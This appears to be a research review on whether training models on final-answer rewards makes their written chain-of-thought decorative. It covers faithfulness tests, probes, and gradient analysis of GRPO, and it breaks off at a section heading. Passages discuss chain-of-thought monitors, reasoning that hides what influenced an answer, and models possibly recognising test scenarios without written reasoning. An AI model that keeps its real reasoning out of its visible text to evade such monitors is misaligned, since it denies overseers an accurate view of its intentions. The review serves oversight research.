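# Does training on final-answer accuracy make chain-of-thought reasoning decorative?

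## Written reasoning, its causal role and the training methods at issue

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, and sometimes it is. In other cases the reasoning is decorative, meaning that the model would have given the same answer with different reasoning or none. Developers now routinely train models on whether the final answer is right, and it is unclear how that affects the link between the reasoning and the answer.

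Suppose two models are told that A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and are asked for A. Both write "B = 5, A = 1 + 5" and answer 6. The first had no value for B until it wrote one down, while the second had already computed the 6 when it finished reading the question. Nobody could tell them apart from the text alone. If we change the line to "B = 7, A = 1 + 7" and ask each model to finish, the first now answers 8 because it needs its written steps, while the second still answers 6.

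Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave problems of this form to nine open-weight models and tested when the answer became available inside the network. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a value from a model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, probes on the question text recovered A at most 17.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing a digit at random. Once the model was writing its steps, probes recovered it more than 97% of the time. Replacing activations with those from a different problem changed the answer when the team did it in the written steps but not when they did it in the question, so these models needed their steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), who probed hidden states across a wider range of tasks, likewise found that models plan only a short way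 ahead of what they have written. However, Kudo's problems are artificial, and the prompts included three worked examples in the same format. Other arithmetic problems have given the opposite result.

### The causal graph

A question can affect a language model's answer through two paths. In the mediated path, the question affects the written reasoning, which then affects the answer. In the direct path, the question affects the answer without going through the written reasoning. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, allows both paths because it can draw on every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), including those in the question, when it writes the next one. How much each path contributes to the answer has to be measured for each model and task.

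Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, did this for four models on six tasks. One task was long addition, such as 625126 + 542611, which the models worked through digit by digit. The team randomly replaced the digits in GPT-3.5-turbo's written reasoning and asked for the answer again. Accuracy on addition fell only from 0.782 to 0.764, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 0.742 to 0.018. They then left the reasoning unchanged and added a wrong suggestion to the prompt ("I think the correct answer is ..."). This time accuracy on addition fell to 0.228, while accuracy on GSM8K did not change. The model therefore relied on its written reasoning to answer the word problems, but largely not to do the addition.

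Of the 24 pairings of model and task, Bao and colleagues classed four as purely mediated, five as purely direct and ten as a mixture. In the remaining five they detected neither path. These five probably include some direct-path cases, because the team intervened on the question side only by rewording the instructions or planting a suggestion, not by changing the problem itself. The models date from 2023, so the proportions will have shifted since, but the same causal graph still applies.

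Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, puts numbers on the two paths. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, start with a question q0 and the reasoning r0 written for it, then produce a variant question q1 with its own reasoning r1. "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" becomes "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", for instance. Write Acc(q, r) for the model's accuracy, scored against the answer to the original question, when it sees question q followed by reasoning r. Then:

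- direct effect = Acc(q0, r0) − Acc(q1, r0), where the question changes and the reasoning stays;
- indirect effect = Acc(q0, r0) − Acc(q0, r1), where the reasoning changes and the question stays.

On GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect, through its written reasoning, of 56.3 points and a direct effect, bypassing that reasoning, of about 1. GPT-4 was more accurate, but its indirect effect was 21 points and its direct effect 30, so its answers depended less on the written reasoning.

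Reliance, the degree to which the answer changes when the reasoning changes and the question does not, corresponds to the indirect effect. Reasoning is decorative to the extent that reliance is low, so a sharp boundary makes little sense. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) give each step of a chain a continuous score for how far the model's confidence in its answer moves when they alter the numbers in that step. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less, though that cut-off is a convention. A chain can also be indispensable as a whole while many of its steps have little effect on the answer. When the team deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps written by another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring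 steps quickly ruined it.

### Four properties that come apart

Researchers often call reasoning "faithful", but the word is too broad because it can refer to at least four properties. The reasoning may be correct, meaning that its steps are true and follow from one another. The answer may rely on it. A reader may be able to check how it reaches the answer without filling in missing steps. And it may disclose what influenced the answer, including influences that a tidy derivation would leave out, such as a hint in the prompt.

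In the addition experiment, grading a model's written reasoning for correctness would have revealed little about whether the model relied on it. Bao and colleagues found that more than 60% of GPT-3.5-turbo's incorrect chains still led to correct answers, as did 74% of GPT-4's. If the models had been following their written reasoning, those errors should have produced wrong sums. Models also sometimes rely completely on incorrect reasoning, following a mistaken step to a mistaken answer.

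Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that whether a model relies on its written reasoning is separate from whether a reader can check it. A model can write a detailed derivation that anyone could verify but that has no causal effect on its answer. Its answer can also depend heavily on notes too vague or incomplete for an outsider to reconstruct the solution.

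Disclosure is the property most easily mistaken for reliance. Suppose a prompt contains the remark "a professor thinks the answer is C". The model writes an argument slanted towards C, never mentions the professor, and then answers C because of the argument. Replacing the argument would change the answer, so reliance is high, but the text omits the most important influence on the answer. Because a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there, a test of reliance cannot replace a test of disclosure. Monitorability, which is how well an observer can infer from the written reasoning what influenced the model's behaviour, depends on several of these properties. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes separate measures for two aspects of it, legibility and coverage.

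### Which tokens each training method reaches

Training adjusts a model's weights to make some tokens more probable in their context and others less probable. The methods at issue differ in which tokens they act on and in how they determine whether to raise or lower a token's probability.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model more likely to reproduce a given target text. In SFT on answers alone, the model sees a question and the target is the answer, so the loss is −log P(answer | question), computed only on the answer tokens. The training text contains no reasoning, so the model learns only on the direct path from question to answer. This training may still change the reasoning the model writes later when a user asks for it, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the direct answers.

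A variant puts the reasoning in the input and still trains only on the answer, with loss −log P(answer | question, reasoning). Paul and colleagues use this as one part of their method. It gives the model practice in reading reasoning but not in writing it. Because the input also includes the question, the model can lower this loss either by using the reasoning or by answering from the question alone. The team therefore added a second loss that trains the model to give a different answer to the same question when the reasoning is altered.

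In SFT on reasoning traces, the reasoning is the target, and each of its tokens receives a training signal. The target usually includes the final answer too, but Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked explanations without final answers because they wanted to teach the method rather than the solutions. In both cases, the loss rewards matching the target but does not measure whether the written reasoning affects the model's answer.

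Distillation is SFT on text that another model produced. Yu and colleagues took their explanations from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Paul and colleagues trained small models on reasoning from GPT-3. A student model trained this way learns to write what the teacher writes, but its answers do not automatically come to depend on that reasoning as the teacher's do. If the student could already answer the question directly, it can learn to write out the teacher's reasoning and still answer without using it.

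Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no target text. The model writes its own responses, reasoning and answer together, and a program checks each answer and supplies the reward. Because the reward depends on the answer and not on the reasoning, it is a final-answer reward, or outcome reward. A common algorithm for turning such rewards into weight updates is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of responses, 64 of them in that work. In the binary version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, response i earns a reward R_i of 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if not. Its advantage is then

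A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two responses in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token in it. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, subject to a cap on the size of the change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update for that question.

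Under RLVR, the reasoning tokens receive the same signal as the answer tokens and no separate signal of their own. In a correct response, steps that the answer needed get the same credit as unnecessary steps and harmless false ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate model scores each step, but RLVR usually omits this.

### Three positions on final-answer rewards

From these mechanics one can argue to quite different conclusions.

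According to the erosion view, rewarding only the final answer removes the pressure on a model to use its written reasoning, because the reward is the same whether or not the answer depended on that reasoning. Once the model can answer well enough directly, it can keep writing plausible reasoning that no longer affects the answer, without losing reward. If this view is right, the model's reliance on its reasoning should fall as training proceeds. The best evidence would be a fall on tasks where the answer used to depend on the reasoning.

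On the preservation view, the same reward should strengthen a model's reliance on written reasoning wherever that reasoning raises accuracy. If written steps make a right answer more likely, responses that use them earn more reward, so training reinforces both the steps and their use. Reliance should fall only where the reasoning did not improve accuracy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism behind this view, in which reinforcement learning does not supervise the reasoning directly but optimises it through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. The paper does not claim that this is enough to keep reasoning readable, and it warns that more training of this kind may make it less so.

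According to the conditional view, training on final-answer accuracy does not consistently raise or lower a model's reliance on its written reasoning. The effect depends on the task and on the starting model, particularly whether the model can already answer directly and whether it already writes usable reasoning. Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to one starting model on 40 different tasks. Reliance rose on some and fell on others, which is at least hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the erosion view.

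The preservation and conditional views both predict that tasks will differ, but they disagree about how much the starting model matters. A model might begin by writing only vague plans on a task where good reasoning would help a great deal. RLVR can reinforce only what the model samples, so the conditional view predicts that the vague plans will persist while training improves the direct path. The preservation view predicts that useful steps will eventually appear and come to dominate. None of the three views requires final-answer rewards to be the only source of decorative reasoning, and that claim would be hard to defend because GPT-3.5-turbo was ignoring its own addition before RLVR came into wide use.

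The dispute matters in practice because some developers and researchers want to oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues propose monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour so that someone can block or review the action. They give two reasons why this might work. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write out its reasoning, because a long series of dependent steps must pass through the written tokens at some point. On easier tasks, it may still tend to do so without needing to. The first reason is much stronger because it implies that the model relies on the text. Even then, as they acknowledge, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. When a model relies little on its chain of thought, innocent-looking text is weak evidence about what the model intends.

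Frontier models are getting better at answering without written reasoning, so fewer tasks require it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff stopped models from writing any reasoning and estimated how long a person would need for questions that the models could still answer half the time. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The figure for frontier models has doubled about once a year since 2019, though the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. The study did not measure how often models answer without relying on written reasoning when they are free to write it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff suggest that three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term planning.

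## How to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning

To measure how much an answer relies on the written reasoning, a researcher has to change that reasoning. This is easy because a language model continues whatever text it receives. The researcher can write the first part of the model's response, including mistakes, and the model will continue as if it had written that part itself.

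In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes, rewording the text and replacing it with dots. Answers changed often on some tasks and rarely on others, and on most tasks larger models relied on their reasoning less. The work predates today's RLVR-trained reasoning models, but most later tests refine one of these interventions.

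### Truncation, inserted errors, filler and swaps

A truncation test stops the reasoning partway and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at several points shows when the answer becomes available. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B on 200 GSM8K problems, stopping the model after each step. The model was right 1.5% of the time before writing anything, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. After one step, it therefore already had about 3.5% of the answers it eventually got right (2% divided by 56%). For Qwen2.5-7B the share was 4.1%.

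Garcia concludes that fewer than 5% of answers are fixed early, so these models work out the answer as they write. The estimates are rough, with 200 problems per model and confidence intervals that reach 9% and 10%. The ratio also counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that settled on a wrong answer at the start and then wrote reasoning to support it.

An inserted-error test alters a step, say from "12 × 2 = 24" to "12 × 2 = 26", and checks whether the answer changes to match. Lanham and colleagues let the model write the rest of the reasoning after the mistake, which gave it a chance to correct itself in writing. Garcia instead gave the model a complete chain containing errors and asked only for the answer. In either version, an answer that changes as the error implies is good evidence that the model used the altered step. An unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored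 the step or that it spotted the mistake.

A filler test replaces the reasoning with meaningless text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied this test to five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, using two-choice questions about anachronisms, the order of objects, social norms and sports. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with "..." and asked again. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

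The team then tested the same models with misleading reasoning. GPT-5 made small edits to each chain so that it pointed to the opposite answer without stating it. On some tasks, this changed far more answers than replacing the reasoning with dots. When Qwen2.5-3B answered questions about anachronisms, the dots changed 10% of its answers and the misleading reasoning changed 78%.

The model could usually answer without its reasoning, but it usually followed the text when the text contradicted the answer it would otherwise have given. Cox and colleagues interpret this as an answer that forms before the reasoning and stays open to revision. Most of these chains were decorative if that means the model could have skipped them, but most of the chains about anachronisms were not if it means the model would have disregarded them whatever they contained. The second definition is closer to the definition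 of reliance used so far, and it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the text can affect the answer. A test of whether the model needs the text cannot replace a test of whether it follows the text, and papers that report a single figure for "faithfulness" can hide the difference.

The filler results also depend on the prompt. On questions about the order of objects, Qwen2.5-3B scored 83.2% with reasoning and 72.4% when told to answer directly, so without reasoning it must have missed at least 13% of the questions it got right with reasoning. Yet replacing the reasoning with dots changed none of the 50 sampled answers. One likely cause, which Cox and colleagues point out in general terms, is that the filler prompt still contained worked examples with full reasoning, while the direct-answer prompt did not. The model may have learned from the examples how to approach the questions,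 even though it wrote no steps itself.

### Scoring one step at a time

The tests described so far treat a chain as a whole, or as a few large pieces. Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step in their True Thinking Score (TTS), which produced the step-by-step figures for Kimi-K2.6 mentioned earlier. They alter a step by adding a random offset between −3 and 3 to its numbers, or by deleting the sentence if it has none.

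Altering one step at a time has an obvious weakness. If a chain derives the same value twice, changing either derivation may have no effect because the other is still there. The team therefore tests each step under two conditions, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. Let y* be the answer the model gives after its full chain, and let P(context, step) be the probability it gives y* when asked immediately after the step. Then:

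- necessity = P(intact, intact) − P(intact, altered);
- sufficiency = P(altered, intact) − P(altered, altered);
- TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence in y* from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact. Judged on necessity alone, the step looks decorative. When the earlier steps are altered too, however, confidence is 0.60 with the original step and 0.15 with the altered one, so the step could support the answer when the earlier steps failed. The TTS averages the two changes, giving ½ (0.01 + 0.45) = 0.23. It uses absolute values so that a mistaken step that lowers confidence in y* also counts as one the model used.

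High scores are rare. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the average step on AIME, a set of competition problems, scored about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH scored 0.005 or less. Many low-scoring steps were calculations, and some were checks. In one example, a Nemotron model simplified an expression to cot x and then verified the result. Corrupting the verification changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth.

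Some steps probably score low because the team asks for the answer too early. At that point, the model has read only the question, the earlier steps and the step under test. Near the start of a long derivation, its probability of y* may be close to zero whether the step is right or wrong, so the step will score close to zero even if everything later builds on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, and they describe the measure as greedy and approximate. The pruning experiment partly addresses this concern, since a model that needed its low-scoring steps could not have lost half of them and kept most of its accuracy.

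They also found some evidence inside the networks. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, then added this difference to the activations on a corrupted step that the model had been ignoring. On one set of competition problems, the distilled Qwen model then switched to a wrong answer in up to 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same size. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model. Whether a model uses a step therefore seems to depend partly on an internal state that researchers can change without editing the text.

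### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning, its activations at that point might already encode the answer. Cox and colleagues looked for this at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. For each model and task, they averaged the activations on training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They then scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with the probe.

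They report the results as AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across the five models, AUC was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and at least 0.993 on social norms. It ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 on sports and from 0.688 to 0.878 on the order of objects, the task on which written reasoning improved accuracy most. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUC on anachronisms was 1.000. Kudo and colleagues could barely find the answer to a chained sum in the same model before it wrote out the steps, so the difference lies in the task.

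A high AUC alone doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects. Given a question about a soldier at Iwo Jima shouting into his iPhone, a probe could succeed by detecting the mismatch between the battle and the phone, whether or not the model later uses that information to answer. To test whether it does, the team added the probe direction to the model's activations while it wrote. This flipped more answers than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases it reasoned correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion.

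Cox and colleagues take the second pattern as a sign that the answer can bypass the written reasoning, but they acknowledge that their set-up allows another explanation. They steered the activations at every token, including those of the final answer, so they may only have biased the choice of answer at the end. Stopping the steering before the answer would have distinguished between the two explanations.

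When they repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model trained to reason, AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed the answers barely more than random pushes did. They speculate that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written tokens. That would support the preservation view, but GPT-OSS differs from the other five models in many ways besides its training method, and they had no earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

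### CIR and SR

Yu and colleagues, whose experiments on 40 tasks are central to the dispute over RLVR, use two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) turns truncation into a single number. Take a question q, a chain of T tokens and the answer y. Cut the chain after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and let p_k be the probability it gives y. With the full chain, the probability is p_T. Then

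CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(Bernoulli(p_k) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T)), summed over k = 1, ..., T.

Bernoulli(p) is the distribution with two outcomes, here "y" with probability p and "anything else" with probability 1 − p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. For two such distributions it works out as

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

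If the model's confidence in its answer is the same after one token as it is at the end, every term is near zero and so is CIR. If its confidence changes only in the last few tokens, most terms are large.

CIR values depend on the base of the logarithm, which Yu and colleagues do not state in the paper. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.5 for the first half of the cuts and 0.9 afterwards. With natural logarithms, each cut in the first half contributes 0.611 − ½ (0.693 + 0.325) = 0.102, each cut in the second half contributes nothing, and CIR is about 0.05. With base 2, CIR is about 0.07 for the same chain, and the largest possible value is 1 instead of 0.69.

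With either logarithm, the example falls below both of the paper's thresholds for low values, 0.1 and 0.15. But on a yes-or-no question, a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would take the model from guessing to a fairly confident answer, and the reasoning would have produced the whole increase. A CIR below 0.1 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model ignored its reasoning. Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with many possible answers, where the probability of a guess starts well below 0.5, which reduces this problem.

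CIR also depends on where in the chain the change happens. In the last two rows of this table, the reasoning raises the answer's probability by the same amount.

| Probability of the answer as the chain grows | CIR, natural log | CIR, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for the first half, then 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 for the first tenth, then 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 for the first nine tenths, then 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

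The middle row describes a model that solves the problem in its first few lines and spends the rest of the chain checking the solution. Its answer depends heavily on those first lines, yet it has the lowest CIR of the three. The bottom row could describe a long derivation that reaches its result at the end. It could also describe a page of irrelevant text followed by "the answer is 12", because CIR leaves any stated answer in the chain.

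Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) is a test of the text, and it does not involve the model that wrote it. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain wherever it appears verbatim, which leaves a cleaned chain t′. They give t′ to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without, telling it to follow the reasoning exactly and to reply "no answer found" if it cannot. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they differ:

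SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

One chain of thought in the experiments, written for a small sudoku, contained only a statement that the model would deduce the missing numbers from the rules. A reader who hadn't seen the puzzle couldn't get the answer from that, but could have if the chain had copied out the grid and filled it in cell by cell.

The paper describes SR as permissive because the second model may supply steps that the chain left out. SR is also 1 if that model fails to find an answer both times. A chain could score well by repeating the question, so the paper adds a stricter version, SR−, that also removes paraphrases of the question. The choice of second model seems to matter little, as scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated with the original ones at 0.97. Even a perfect SR would not show whether the answer depended on the chain.

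### Three ways to misread a result

If a model can solve a question without written reasoning, its answer survives corrupted steps, so the corruption test reveals little about which steps would matter if the model had to use them. Garcia's first control is therefore to ask the question with no chain. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B scored 6% this way and 97% with a correct chain supplied, so it needed the chain. If the two scores had been close, Garcia would not have interpreted the effect of corrupting particular steps. Close scores would still help answer whether reasoning is decorative, because they would show that the model could do about as well without the chain, though not that it ignored the chain when it had one.

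An inserted-error test can also miss a model's reliance on its reasoning if the model corrects the error. A capable model that reads "12 × 2 = 26" may notice the mistake and use 24. The test would then show no effect, even though the model had read the step closely. Something like this may have happened in another of Garcia's experiments, in which chains had no final answer line. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 96% with the chain intact, and 94%, 90% or 92% when the first, middle or last third was corrupted. No single third seemed important, yet accuracy without the chain was only 6%. The model could have been correcting the errors or using the intact parts to work around them. In either case, adding up the effects of corrupting each third would have badly underestimated its reliance on the whole chain.

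The main confound in Garcia's paper works in the other direction and makes reliance look stronger than it is. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and the model was mostly copying that line. When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did no harm. When he removed only the answer line and repeated the test, accuracy fell by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%, which means sensitivity to late errors had dropped about 19-fold.

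The paper gives the sample behind the 76-point drop as 100 problems in some places and 300 in others, so the exact ratio deserves less weight than its size. A further experiment supports the same explanation. Garcia crossed correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems for each combination, and recorded how often Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
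|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 5 points when the answer line was correct, while a wrong answer line lowered it by 60 points when the reasoning was correct. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when the answer came at the end of the reasoning, but only 2% of the time when it came in a header before the question.

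Garcia's other two controls follow from this. Researchers should record where each chain states its answer, and ideally rerun the test with that line removed. They should also corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, because testing only one position can't show whether the model calculated its answer or copied it. The pattern reversed on problems whose chains had no answer line. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80% to 3% when Garcia corrupted the first third of the chains, which defined the quantities, but fell by only 10 points when he corrupted the last third.

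Removing the line can itself introduce errors. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence avoided this, but accuracy before any corruption still fell from 61% to 27% because many of the model's correct answers had depended on the line.

Garcia also reran a test in the style of Lanham and colleagues and found that its conclusion about late steps no longer held once the answer line was removed. He used his own data and small open-weight models, so his result shows how such a test can go wrong, but not that the 2023 results were wrong. Larger models also copied the answer line less, at least among the models he tried. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed a wrong answer line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so once in 100 problems. Copying is therefore a bigger concern for training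 experiments on small models. Yu and colleagues work mostly with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the range where Garcia found copying strongest.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Most of these tests measure one model at one point in time. To find out whether training made reasoning decorative, researchers have to run the same test on at least two checkpoints, and a test that is reasonable for one checkpoint can be misleading when used to compare two.

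CIR can fall just because the chain gets longer. If the answer's probability is 0.1 for the first 50 tokens of a 100-token chain and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is 0.18 in natural logarithms. If training then adds 100 tokens of checking, those first 50 tokens make up only a quarter of the chain, and CIR falls to 0.09 even though the answer depends on them as much as before. The full curve of p_k would show this, especially if it included the probability with no reasoning, which the sum leaves out. A rise in that starting probability would show that the direct path had improved. If it stayed low and the curve rose sooner, the model would still need its reasoning but would be finishing the essential part earlier.

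The share of steps with a low TTS has a similar weakness, because it rises when a model writes more redundant steps, even if the useful ones matter just as much. Researchers who report the share would also need to report the number of high-scoring steps.

Tests that insert errors into the reasoning are hard to interpret because a final-answer reward favours a model that catches its own mistakes. After training, its answers may become less sensitive to errors even as it reads its reasoning more carefully. One check is to let the model continue writing and see whether it openly corrects the error. Another is to swap in a complete, internally consistent chain that leads to a different answer, as Paul and colleagues did when they measured the indirect effect. This chain has no faulty step to correct, so the model can reject it only by comparing it with the question.

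A filler test can show that a later checkpoint has become better at answering without reasoning. It is less reliable when it suggests that the checkpoint has become worse at this. A model trained to write long chains may do badly after a bare "..." because the format is unfamiliar, which would make it look more reliant on its reasoning than it is.

Swaps are the easiest test to interpret, provided that both checkpoints read the same text. If each checkpoint reads an edited version of its own reasoning, their results could differ because they write different reasoning or because they use it differently. Transplants, which give one checkpoint the reasoning that another wrote, can distinguish between these causes.

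Probes can show whether training makes the answer available before the reasoning starts. Researchers would have to fit a new probe at each checkpoint, because training also changes how the network represents information. A higher probe AUC would not show whether the model uses that early information or works out the answer again in the written reasoning. SR can show that the text has become vaguer or clearer. A fall in SR would matter to anyone trying to read the reasoning, but it cannot establish that the answer no longer depends on the text. Testing whether the model discloses what influenced its answer requires hint tests, which plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

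## What a final-answer reward does to the reasoning tokens

Training on a final-answer reward changes the reasoning as well as the answer. Separating the two effects algebraically supports part of the erosion view and weakens another.

### Splitting the gradient

To answer a question q, a model writes a chain of thought c with probability π(c|q) and then an answer a with probability π(a|q,c). The second factor contains both the direct path and the last leg of the mediated path, since the answer can depend on q, on c or on both. Let R(a) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let V(q,c) be the chance of a correct answer once the model has written c:

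V(q,c) = Σ_a π(a|q,c) R(a).

The expected reward on the question is the average of V over the chains the model might write:

J(q) = Σ_c π(c|q) V(q,c).

Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J, which is the gradient ∇J. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives two parts. Using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, they are:

- reasoning part = E_c[ V(q,c) ∇log π(c|q) ];
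- answer part = E_c,a[ R(a) ∇log π(a|q,c) ].

The probabilities of all possible chains sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so ∇log π(c|q) averages to zero over chains. Subtracting a constant from V therefore leaves the reasoning part unchanged. If the constant is the mean of V over chains, V̄(q), then

reasoning part = E_c[ (V(q,c) − V̄(q)) ∇log π(c|q) ].

Training raises a chain's probability if it leads to correct answers more often than the model's average chain for that question, and lowers it if it does so less often. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two parts and builds a training method on them. When only one string counts as correct, V is the probability that the model gives that string, so the method computes V directly instead of sampling an answer and checking it.

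If V is the same for every chain, the bracket is always zero and the reasoning part vanishes, so the reward doesn't favour any chain over another. The erosion view is right that nothing in the reward makes such a model follow its written reasoning. But the reward doesn't push the model towards unused reasoning either, because a chain the model ignores when answering earns the same reward as one it follows, if both succeed equally often.

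The reasoning part can vanish even when the reasoning is not decorative, because the average covers only the chains that the model writes. If a model always writes a sound derivation and follows it, V is close to 1 for every chain it samples, so the reward provides almost no further training signal for the reasoning. The model would still answer wrongly if given a corrupted derivation. Reliance tests can detect this dependence because they supply text that the model would not have written.

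### Two chains and a closing gap

Suppose that a model has only two chains for a question and writes each of them half the time. Let p be the probability of the first chain and z its log-odds, or logit. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p),

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(V₁ − V₂).

The difference V₁ − V₂ measures how much the model relies on the chain. If the model succeeds 90% of the time after the first chain and 50% after the second, the gradient on the choice between them is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the direct path then improves until the model succeeds 88% of the time even after the second chain, the gradient falls to a twentieth of that, 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005.

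GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 with mean μ, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.458 in the first case and 0.313 in the second. The smaller divisor partly offsets the drop in the gradient, which falls about 14-fold instead of 20-fold.

| | Success rates 0.9 and 0.5 | Success rates 0.9 and 0.88 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the choice of chain | 0.1 | 0.005 | 20-fold |
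| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 0.218 | 0.016 | 14-fold |
| Variance of the reward | 0.21 | 0.098 | 2-fold |
| Variance due to the choice of chain | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 400-fold |

The answer part of the gradient can improve the direct path. With respect to the log-odds of a correct answer after chain c, this part is π(c|q) V(1 − V). At the start of the example, it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 after the better chain and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 after the weaker one. The gradient toward a correct answer is therefore larger after the weaker chain, where there is more room to improve.

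These pressures act at the same time. If the three log-odds move at the rates given by their gradients, then when the model's success rate after the weaker chain reaches 88%, its success rate after the better chain is 97%, and it writes the better chain about 81% of the time. The gap between the two success rates has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.09, so training has made the choice of chain matter less while teaching the model to prefer the better one. If the answers had improved more slowly, the model would have settled on the better chain first, and its answers after the weaker chain would have nearly stopped improving because it rarely wrote that chain.

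The size of the answer part of the gradient after a bad chain depends on the objective. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones that train the model at full weight to give the reference answer after any chain. In their example, a chain ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. They suspect that training a model to say 6 at that point teaches it to disregard what it wrote. A final-answer reward also trains the model to say 6 there, but the gradient scales with V. If the model says 6 after that chain 10% of the time, the gradient on the log-odds is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.9 at full weight.

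### Why unused text can stay

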